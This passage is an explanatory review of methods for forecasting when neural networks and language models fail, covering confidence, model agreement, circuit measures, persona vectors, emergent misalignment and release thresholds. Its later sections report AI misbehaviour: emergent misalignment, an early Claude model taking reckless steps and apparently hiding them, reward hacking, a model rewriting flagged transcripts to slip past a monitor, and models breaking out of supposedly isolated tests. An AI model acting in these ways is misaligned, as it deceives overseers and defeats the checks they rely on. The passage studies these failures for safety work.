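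Five are above 0.7, so the predicted accuracy is 50%. Average confidence would have suggested 71%.

Garg and colleagues report that this method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. Their tests covered corruptions, re-collected datasets, new subpopulations and several natural shifts. ATC needs only one network and no extra training. It assumes that the share of examples above the confidence threshold still matches accuracy on the new data, so it overestimates accuracy if the network is confidently wrong there.

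### Agreement between models

Two networks agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when neural networks' accuracies on new data, plotted against their held-out accuracies, lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the new data from held-out accuracy.

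In the earlier example, the reference points came from labelled data. Suppose instead that one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of the familiar images and 69.1% of the new ones, and another pair on 97.7% and 93.3%. These points give the same line as before, so for a network with 93.3% held-out accuracy, the predicted accuracy on the new images is again 84.1%, but the prediction now requires no labels from the new source.

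Predicting failures from agreement between models requires several networks, which someone evaluating a single purchased model may not have. The prediction can also be wrong when the networks share a mistake. If they all recognize cows by the grass, they may give the same wrong answer for a cow on a beach.

### Results on natural shifts

Yu and colleagues tested both methods on the 29 shifted datasets of their benchmark. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for some of these datasets.

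| Dataset | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected images | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| PACS | Style | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| CelebA | Underrepresented subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Underrepresented subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 |

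Agreement between models was an almost perfect predictor on the re-collected ImageNet images, but on Camelyon17 it tended to rank worse networks above better ones. Both methods predicted poorly on the X-rays, where a reliable forecast would be especially valuable.

Yu and colleagues also show how earlier evaluations overstated how well such methods work. Researchers had mostly tested the methods on artificial corruptions, where they work best. Some had computed correlations only among networks of the same architecture, and most of those correlations exceeded 0.95.

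Shortcuts are a more likely cause of the failures than the subgroups' small size. When Yu and colleagues tested five methods on one PACS class at a time, average correlations were still between 0.64 and 0.79. Unlike the CelebA subgroups, those classes had no strong shortcut attached to them.

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy estimates based on held-out accuracy, ATC and agreement were off by an average of 4.9 to 6.3 points for 48 networks on three datasets of photographs, drawings and other styles. Held-out accuracy, which uses no images from the new source, did about as well as agreement and better than ATC.

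### Two hospitals with the same slides

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data alone cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs. Even someone who knew the training distribution and the distribution of new inputs perfectly would have to assume enough about the shift to determine how the new labels depend on the inputs.

A hypothetical network labels dark tissue patches as tumours and light ones as healthy. A new hospital supplies 1,000 unlabelled patches, of which 840 are dark. At least two possible worlds fit this count. In world A, the new hospital's patches are darker, but a dark patch is as likely to contain a tumour as it was at the training hospital. In world B, the new hospital has more tumour patches, but tumours and healthy tissue each look as they did at the training hospital.

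| Patches | Training hospital | New hospital, world A | New hospital, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, tumour | 450 | 630 | 810 |
| Dark, healthy | 150 | 210 | 30 |
| Light, tumour | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| Light, healthy | 350 | 140 | 70 |
| **All dark patches** | **600** | **840** | **840** |
| **Network's accuracy** | **80%** | **77%** | **88%** |

The network and the 1,000 patches are the same in both worlds, but the accuracy differs by 11 points. The ranking of two networks can also change. A useless network that calls every patch a tumour would be right 65% of the time in world A and 90% in world B, so it would beat the first network only in world B.

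World A is an example of covariate shift and world B of label shift. These are two of the most common assumptions in the field, and Garg and colleagues use the same pair in their example. If the new labels could be anything, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Internal measurements don't solve the problem, because the network's weights, margins and representations are also identical in the two worlds, and so is any number computed from them. Such measurements can only replace the assumption that confidence keeps its meaning with a different one, such as that a network which recognizes cows by the grass will fail when the grass is missing. The new assumption may be better, but checking this requires labelled data from real shifts.

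### Predicting performance from circuits

A circuit is the set of connections inside a network that produces a particular behaviour. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use circuits to predict how vision transformers will perform under same-label shift. They score each connection by how much the network's outputs change when they replace the signal along it with its average. In practice, they estimate these scores from gradients because testing every connection separately would take too long.

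Peng and colleagues choose a model before deployment by computing its dependency depth bias, which measures how much the network relies on deep layers compared with shallow ones. Networks that relied more on deep layers tended to do better on shifted images. They report that their measure's correlation with performance was on average 13.4% better than that of existing predictors. The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives separate results for each pair of training and test sources, and the table averages the rank correlations for the version of the measure based on connections to the network's output.

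| Dataset | Pairs | Held-out accuracy | Thresholded confidence | Dependency depth bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (style) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Camelyon17 (hospital) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Terra Incognita (camera location) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

For PACS, the circuits hardly improve the ranking. For Camelyon17, they improve on held-out accuracy but barely on confidence. The gain is clearest for Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera images, where held-out accuracy and confidence both do worse.

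Some of the correlation probably comes from differences in pretraining. The networks started from six kinds of weights. Those that started from random weights averaged 20% accuracy on shifted PACS images, and those pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images averaged 24%. The other four groups averaged 66% to 70%. A measure could rank most pairs of weak and strong networks correctly just by separating the two weak groups from the other four. A developer already knows which weights a network started from, so correlations within each group would be a better test.

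The measure also depends on the chosen boundary between shallow and deep layers. For one version, R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.75 across five boundaries, and identifying the best one required labelled data from the shifted distribution.

Peng and colleagues monitor a deployed network by computing a circuit shift score, which compares the network's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones. One version ranks the connections in each circuit by importance and uses the rank correlation between the two circuits. If four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on familiar images and 2, 1, 3, 4 on new ones, the correlation is 0.8. A lower correlation means the network is processing the new images less like the familiar ones, and Peng and colleagues treat this as a warning.

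The researchers report an average improvement of 34.1% over existing predictors for this task. However, the PACS test had only three distinct sources. They split each at random into three parts to get nine data points, and parts of the same source will have similar scores and accuracies. The tests on Camelyon17, with 34 slides, and on ImageNet, with 27 shifted sets, have more variety.

An alarm also needs a threshold. Peng and colleagues calibrate theirs on artificially altered images, including fog, noise, blur and cartoon effects. A threshold chosen this way may not suit a new hospital's scanner.

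Both circuit measures require unlabelled images from the target, according to Banerjee and colleagues. They also require access to the network's internals and more computation. Finding the circuit for a batch of 32 images takes about 1.6 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.12 seconds for an ordinary prediction. The extra time is acceptable for choosing a model but could be a burden for continuous monitoring.

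### Circuits without target data

Banerjee and colleagues try to avoid using images from the target. Their circuit alignment score requires training data from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. For each class, they extract the network's circuit on each source. The score for two sources is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. If the cat circuits have a similarity of 0.9, the truck circuits 0.7, and the two cat–truck comparisons 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

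The score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen source was 0.88 on PACS, 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet. Held-out accuracy reached 0.73, 0.68 and 0.62. Older internal measures did much worse: the PAC-Bayes measure scored between 0.35 and 0.44, the path norm between 0.29 and 0.37, and sharpness about 0.14. (*Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) also finds no measure that predicts consistently both with and without a shift. Some that are nearly useless in-distribution become highly predictive under one shift and reverse under another.)

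Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled sources grows, but the proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy under shift have higher alignment scores. They support this assumption with the measured correlations, and the two-hospital example shows why such a proof needs an assumption of this kind. In a footnote, they attribute the true accuracies to DomainBed, a public testbed for methods of generalizing to new sources, but they don't explain how it covers all 48 networks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

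The rivals also did worse in this study than in others. These are rank correlations on PACS from three studies:

| Predictor | Yu and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.72 | |
| Each study's own circuit measure | | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The alignment score reached 0.88 in Banerjee and colleagues' own comparison, well ahead of its rivals. Held-out accuracy matched that figure on Peng and colleagues' networks, and agreement between models exceeded it on Yu and colleagues' networks. These results show that a circuit measure's advantage depends heavily on the networks in the comparison. They do not establish which predictor is best, because the three studies used different networks.

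Simple predictors are also hard to beat in language models. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that circuits add information to existing predictors of whether an answer is correct. But the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, explained at least as much of the variance as the circuits did.

### The predictors side by side

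Of the predictors in this table, only held-out accuracy, thresholded confidence and agreement do not require access to the network's internals. Correlations are rank correlations with accuracy on shifted data unless otherwise noted.

| Predictor | Data required | Shifts tested | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Labelled data from the training source | Corruptions, re-collection, style, place, time | R² of 0.98 or more on several shifts, but almost no guide on Camelyon17 (Miller and colleagues) |
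| Thresholded confidence | The same, plus unlabelled target data | The same, plus subgroups | 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, 0.05 on CheXpert (Yu and colleagues) |
| Agreement | The same as for thresholded confidence, plus several networks | The same, plus subgroups | 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, −0.64 on Camelyon17 (Yu and colleagues) |
| Dependency depth bias | Unlabelled target data | Style, hospital, camera location | Averages of 0.83 to 0.90 on three datasets (Peng and colleagues) |
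| Circuit shift score | Unlabelled target data, plus labelled altered images to set an alarm | Style, hospital, time and region, corruptions | Average improvement of 34.1% over existing predictors (Peng and colleagues) |
| Circuit alignment score | Training data from several sources | Style | 0.79 to 0.88 on three datasets (Banerjee and colleagues) |
| Sharpness | Labelled training data | Style | 0.13 to 0.14 on three datasets (Banerjee and colleagues) |
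| PAC-Bayes measure | Labelled training data | Style | 0.35 to 0.44 on three datasets (Banerjee and colleagues) |
| Effective dimension and utility | Labelled training data | New classes | Right in 73% of comparisons between two sets of weights, against 67% for always choosing the older set (Chou and colleagues) |

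## Language models: forecasting failures from activations and attention

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers, and they are hard to apply to large language models. To compute effective dimension, for example, Chou and colleagues group a network's representations into one cloud per class. A language model has no comparable classes. It picks the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large vocabulary, and a cloud of all the contexts in which the next word is "the" is little help in predicting whether the model will give dangerous advice.

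The generalization gap is less useful too. In the image studies it nearly equalled the test error because training error was close to zero. Training seldom brings a language model's loss that low, because in most sentences several words could reasonably come next. Large models are also expensive to train, so researchers don't have hundreds of comparable ones. The failure may also be a behaviour, such as encouraging a crime, instead of a wrong label. Researchers usually have a second language model grade such behaviour, which introduces grading errors.

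Weight spectra and the local learning coefficient avoid some of these problems, but they describe a whole network or layer and can't identify which questions a model will get wrong. To forecast particular failures, researchers have instead compared many questions put to one model, many small models trained for the purpose, or many fine-tuned versions of one large model.

### Angles between facts

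A language model may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict such failures without asking the model the combined question.

Lu and colleagues' explanation starts from superposition, in which a model represents more features (directions in activation space that stand for something) than it has dimensions. These directions therefore can't all be at right angles. If two features are active together and point in similar directions, a noisy reading of one picks up part of the other. In theory, a perfect decoder could still separate them if few features were active at once and there were no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real models separate them less well.

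To make a prediction, they put the two simple questions to the model separately and record the activations at the last token of each, at one chosen layer. They subtract the average activations for questions of the same type, which leaves one vector *a*<sub>i</sub> per question. The compositional interference of a set *S* of such vectors is

$$\text{CI}=\max_{i\in S}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\neq i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|$$

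For two vectors, interference is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and an interference of 0.3, while vectors at right angles have an interference of 0. Higher interference should mean more failures.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 26 sets of two-step questions. They kept only questions for which the model had answered both simple parts correctly, so any failure came from combining them. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, they report a correlation of −0.855 between interference and accuracy (an appendix gives its size as 0.885). To calculate it, they sorted the questions by interference, divided them into bins and used each bin's average accuracy. For individual questions the correlation is −0.210, so interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

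They also measured how well interference identifies failures. They ranked the questions from highest to lowest interference, calculated at each failure the share of questions up to that point that were failures, and averaged those shares. A random order scores roughly the overall failure rate.

| Model | Correlation, individual questions | Score of a random order | Score of ordering by interference |
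|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The results agree across three models from different developers, but the gains are modest. Measuring interference could help a tester decide which questions to write first, though it would be little help in predicting whether a particular answer will be right. Lu and colleagues also don't compare interference with an obvious alternative predictor, the model's confidence on the two simple questions.

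In a second task, they predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language, using the angles between the English version of the fact and directions typical of that language. Ranking facts this way beat a random order in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B, and in 19 of 20 model-language pairs for two other models. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because Qwen learned some facts directly in Chinese. Predicting which topics would be hard in a given language worked less well. On held-out facts, the correlation was significant in only five of the ten languages. Japanese, which the paper's main text presents as an example of a strong correlation, was not one of the five.

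The measurement is a real forecast for each combined question because it uses only the simple parts. But the method as a whole still required knowledge of the failures, because Lu and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on a tenth of the data, including the model's answers to the combined questions. Subtracting the averages was also essential. Without that step, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B changed sign, to 0.178, and ordering by interference did slightly worse than a random order.

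Lu and colleagues ran a control experiment to test how much of the predictive signal is specific to each network. They trained small transformers to carry out commands such as "jump twice", using the same data and settings but different random seeds, and kept 75 of them. They then tried to predict each network's failures with its own interference ranking and with the rankings of the other 74. If the rankings were interchangeable, a network's own would place 38th on average, counting up from the worst predictor. The actual average was 42nd. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the predictive information was common to all the networks.

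### Attention patterns

Li and colleagues made predictions about whole networks instead of single questions. They tried to predict which of their 270 bracket-matching transformers would count brackets and which would check the nesting when given unfamiliar strings like `)(`.

Li and colleagues based their predictions on attention. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. The researchers examined these weights at the end of each familiar string. Some heads separated the positions where closing parentheses up to that point outnumber opening ones from all other positions. In `())`, only the third position meets this condition, and in a properly nested string none do. If a head made this separation in at least 80% of the relevant strings, they called it hierarchical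 and predicted that a network with such a head would check the nesting.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, the prediction was right for 96% of those with a hierarchical head, but it missed about a third of the networks that checked the nesting.

Li and colleagues also compared the heads with the hyperparameters as predictors, which much of the work on representations does not do. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another type, so 0.5 is chance.

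| Predictor | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer already knows how networks with the same depth and weight decay behave, examining a network's internals adds little. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, these hyperparameters are almost useless for predicting failures, but attention patterns still predict them, though less well.

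In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds, not their hyperparameters. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the grammar moves "does" to the front, while one with a cruder rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. The training sentences fitted both rules. On these sentences, 59 of the models had an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb. The reported precision and recall imply that about 45 of those 59 followed the grammar on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without such a head.

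These 349 separately trained networks are a much larger sample than most studies of language models have, but the networks are tiny. The researchers also knew what to look for. They defined a hierarchical head by the condition that distinguishes nesting from counting, which someone who had never thought of strings like `)(` would have had no reason to do. The general attention statistics don't depend on that definition, but Li and colleagues had to fit the predictor to networks whose behaviour on those strings they had already measured.

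The heads do not necessarily cause the behaviour they predict. When the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly, many of the networks became better at rejecting badly nested strings. The most common type of hierarchical head seems to interfere with the nesting rule, even though its presence is a good sign that a network has learned the rule.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) report in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that, in their tasks, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour were better than other features at predicting whether its answers to shifted inputs would be correct. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, although it sounds like the opposite, because Huang and colleagues predict whether outputs are correct, whereas Li and colleagues predict which rule a network has learned. A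 side effect of learning a rule can identify the networks that learned it even if it doesn't help them apply the rule.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It produces two groups of activations, with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their means.

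Suppose that a model's average activations are (3, 1) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0), so only the first coordinate matters. A response with activations (2.5, 4) is closer to the flattering average along this direction. Subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations makes the model less flattering, and tracking the projection onto the vector over time monitors the trait. Projecting training data onto the vector could also forecast flattery, since examples with larger projections should make the model more flattering.

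Using a persona vector requires naming the trait first, but it doesn't require a model that has already gone wrong. The direction also seems to exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that these vectors could still steer the finished version.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related forecast that doesn't require a trait direction. They ran candidate training data through a model, averaged the activations at the last token, and added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. This is meant to make the model behave as it would after fine-tuning on the data. The data had a hidden bias, for example towards pandas, but people and language models had screened out anything that looked related.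 The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Three of the four forecasts have the right direction, although the one for Reagan is far too low. The forecast for New York is completely wrong. These weren't strict forecasts, because the researchers tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, and nobody could have known before fine-tuning which multiple would work best. Still, the activations contained some information that GPT-4o missed, since it detected no bias in the same data. The researchers repeated the test on two other models.

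### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI's summary *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes emergent misalignment as broad bad behaviour that results from training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code. In one example, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. This case is a good test of whether internal measurements can warn of failures, because the training data contain nothing about robbing banks.

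Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million. The search had three steps:

1. Measure every feature's average activation on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning.
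2. Take the 1,000 most promising features from those whose activation rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep those that most strongly cause misbehaviour.

Ten features remained. Adding the most powerful one, called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

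The researchers found the feature active in every misaligned model they examined, and its average increase separated those models from the aligned ones. In some cases it indicated that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers detected any. They propose using such features as an early-warning system.

This system could warn a developer about the second case of emergent misalignment, but it is less clear that it would have caught the first. The search began with models known to misbehave, prompts that brought out the misbehaviour, and a grader that recognized it. But the toxic persona feature had the tenth-largest increase in activation among the 2.1 million features. A developer who routinely compared features before and after fine-tuning, and read descriptions of the ten that had grown most, might have noticed it without having heard of emergent misalignment.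 That would have depended on the prompts, though. The ranking comes from prompts about quick money and ruling the world, and a developer fine-tuning a coding assistant would more likely have compared the models on code. A developer who did think of those 44 prompts could also have found the misbehaviour just by reading the models' answers.

The ranking averages over nine misaligned models, but all nine are versions of GPT-4o, so they are weak evidence about models from other developers. Some evidence suggests that versions of the same model share a mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their link to misalignment and found that three of the top five locations recurred in every fine-tuned version it studied, though heads in the same location don't necessarily perform the same function.

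Monitoring only the toxic persona feature would also miss part of the change. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from OpenAI, found features whose activation fell during fine-tuning and showed that reactivating some of them realigned the models.

Another proposed signal, an abrupt change of direction in the weights during fine-tuning, has held up less well. Turner and colleagues had reported such a change at about the time that misalignment appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and measured how sharply the path of the added weights turned at each point. In the first phase the measure spiked at about step 200, but the spike didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether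 the model was getting better or worse.

Rao and colleagues also found that the behaviour was easy to misread. At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model's behaviour and make it resistant to further bad advice. But the sound answers were longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. An internal measurement that matched the first results might have been tracking answer length.

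### Warnings before fine-tuning

All these signals can be measured only after fine-tuning has begun. A model's behaviour before fine-tuning seems to be uninformative, though it would be the easiest earlier warning to check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different data. Some misbehaved much less than others before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

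Activations recorded before fine-tuning do better, but for a narrower purpose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on several hundred to over a thousand test questions and used them to predict how harmless the answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fitting the predictor required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer can use it to help find the worst answers of a model that has already been tested, but not to predict whether misalignment will occur at all.

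The main rival to these methods predicts failures without looking inside the model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model read samples of a fine-tuning dataset and rate how coherently and how broadly the examples encouraged bad behaviour. They used a simple statistical model to combine these ratings with how often the failure had occurred in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model had misbehaved before fine-tuning. They fitted the statistical model on data from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, with datasets not used in the fitting.

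In 80% of comparisons, the forecaster gave a higher probability to a failure that occurred than to one that didn't. Leading language models that just read examples and guessed scored between 48% and 65%. Predictions based only on the target model's earlier behaviour scored 41%, slightly worse than chance, which agrees with the result from *Alignment Pretraining*.

This test covered 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, which makes it broader than any test of the activation methods. The method also works for models whose weights are secret. However, the test measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to open conversation. The method might also fail on data like the panda examples, where a reader cannot see the bias. No study has yet compared the two approaches on the same fine-tuning runs.

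Chen and colleagues' forecaster also needs someone to name the failure. They suggest testing it on unknown failures by leaving some kinds out when fitting the forecaster, then checking whether its rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour still signals a problem. They have not yet run that test.

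## What a deployment decision needs from a measurement

To decide whether to release a finished model, a developer needs a threshold for the measurement and needs to know how often the measurement is wrong on either side of it. A good ranking of models or failures doesn't provide this information. The developer also needs to know how common the failure is, because this strongly affects how likely a warning is to be correct.

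### A threshold applied to 1,000 models

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden failure, and a measurement flags 80% of those and 10% of the other 950. It then flags 40 bad models and 95 good ones, 135 in all, so only 30% of the flagged models are bad. It passes the other 865 models, of which 10 (1.2%) are bad.

The table keeps these error rates and changes only how common the failure is.

| Bad models per 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged models that are bad | Passed | Share of passed models that are bad |
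|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 893 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 865 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 760 | 5.3% |
| 500 | 450 | 89% | 550 | 18% |

A bad model is eight times as likely as a good one to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds that a model is bad by eight. If 50 of 1,000 models are bad, a flag raises those odds from 1:19 to 8:19. For a failure nobody has seen before, the starting odds are a guess, so the final odds are too.

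Whether to act on a flag depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose withholding a good model is a loss of 1 unit and releasing a bad one is a loss of 20. With 950 good models and 50 bad ones, releasing everything loses 1,000 units and withholding everything loses 950. Withholding only the flagged models loses 295 units, 95 from false alarms and 200 from the 10 bad models it misses, so the measurement is very useful. If each miss is a loss of 200 units instead, withholding only the flagged models loses 2,095, while withholding everything still loses 950. The two policies break even when a miss is about 86 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the measurement isn't accurate enough to justify releasing even the unflagged models.

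These error rates are also optimistic. If the measurement has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread among good and bad models, achieving them requires ranking the bad model as riskier in 93% of pairs made up of one good and one bad model. If the measurement ranked only 80% of pairs correctly, catching the same 40 bad models would require flagging about 36% of the good ones, and only about one in ten flagged models would be bad.

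### Where the error rates come from

To estimate a measurement's error rates, a developer needs models whose failures are already known. If the measurement flags four of five models known to fail, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 28% to 99%. If it flags 40 of 50, the interval still runs from about 66% to 90%.

Nobody has 50 large language models with the same known failure and separate origins. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released at least five major models between June and November 2026, but related models don't count as independent evidence. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, that model's training included reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models. A quirk that makes the measurement wrong on one Claude model could easily make it wrong on the next.

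Developers can also make bad models on purpose. Anthropic has trained misaligned models to see how easily misalignment arises, but it used the Claude Sonnet 4 generation and warns that the results may not carry over to the much more capable Mythos Preview. A planted failure may also look different inside a network from one that developed by accident.

A threshold is harder to transfer to new models than a ranking. Constrained margins follow different trends in shallow and deep networks, the local learning coefficient grows with width, and changing only the optimizer can shift the path norm by orders of magnitude. If a developer calibrates a threshold on last year's architecture and training recipe, every new model may fail it, or all of them may pass.

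The failure may also differ from those used for calibration. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Anthropic reports that the most concerning behaviour in early pilot use appeared when its own staff used the model in complex settings, not in its evaluation suite. Monitoring had picked up loosely similar behaviour during training, but it wasn't clear how that would carry over to real use, and the company admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. An internal measurement calibrated on failures from the evaluation suite could have missed the most concerning behaviour.

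### Optimizing the measurement

A measurement can stop predicting generalization once developers try to improve a model's score on it. Training image classifiers for larger margins, for example, enlarged the margins without making the classifiers more accurate on clean, plentiful data. Anthropic calls the general problem "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, and points out that it doesn't require training on the measurement directly. Repeatedly adjusting a model and checking the measurement can have a similar effect.

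Suppose developers retrain every flagged model among the 1,000 and measure it again, up to five attempts in all. If retraining doesn't remove the failure and each attempt is independent, a bad model with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing at least once. Nearly all the good models pass too. About 34 of the roughly 984 models that eventually pass are bad, or 3.4%, compared with 1.2% when each model got one attempt. The measurement loses most of its value even though nobody trained against it or tried to cheat.

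Anthropic ran a related test on a monitor that reads transcripts of training episodes for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The monitor reliably caught about 90% of the hacks tested. The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite flagged transcripts to make the hacks harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still detected every hack often enough to count it as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that level. This is a rare measurement of how much protection a detector loses when something optimizes against it, though the monitor reads text rather than activations.

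To limit the problem, Anthropic treats its main monitors and audits like a test set. When one reveals an issue, the developers build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it and test fixes on that. The data for the fix come from a third source. This is sensible, but a technical error still exposed Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic reports no such lapse for monitors based on activations.

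### How much reliability each use demands

Choosing between candidate models requires the least from a measurement. If a developer is going to release one of two equally accurate models anyway, a measurement helps if it picks the better one more than half the time. It needs no threshold, and it only has to work for that architecture and training recipe. The developer should still check that it provides information beyond the hyperparameters and held-out accuracy.

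A developer can tolerate many false alarms from a measurement used to choose which models to test further, as long as the follow-up test is reliable and requires few resources. In the example, testing the 135 flagged models would reveal 40 failures, compared with about seven for 135 models chosen at random. The developer should also test some unflagged models to estimate how many failures the measurement misses.

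Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind, made after Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. That is more than two million flagged transcripts per incident, which is far too many for people to read but tolerable when a language model does the reading. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures when a scan uses internal measurements instead of text.

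Monitoring training is more demanding because the measurement has to be stable over time. But developers compare a model with its own earlier versions, so the threshold doesn't have to transfer between architectures. Persona vectors suit this use, but frequent checks make false alarms likely. With a 1% chance of one at each of 200 independent checks, the chance of at least one is 87%. If developers change the training after every alarm, they are also optimizing for the measurement.

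A measurement must be most reliable when it is used to approve or block a release. Blocking a model based on a measurement alone requires a low rate of false alarms. A developer who approves one that way needs a low rate of misses, including for failures unlike any in the calibration set, and this is much harder to establish. A flag can still be a good reason to delay a release and run more tests, but the measurement is then being used to decide where to test.

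### What Anthropic relies on now

Anthropic's release documents from 2026 describe several internal measurements, all based on activations. Some are used to screen conversations after release, and others to check whether behavioural tests are trustworthy. Neither kind serves as a pass mark for a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probe on the model's activations that examines all traffic for signs of harmful cyber use. If the probe flags something, a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. This decision is based on an internal measurement with a threshold, but it concerns only one conversation. Developers can collect or generate many harmful and harmless conversations, so they can estimate the probe's error rates in a way that isn't possible for whole models.

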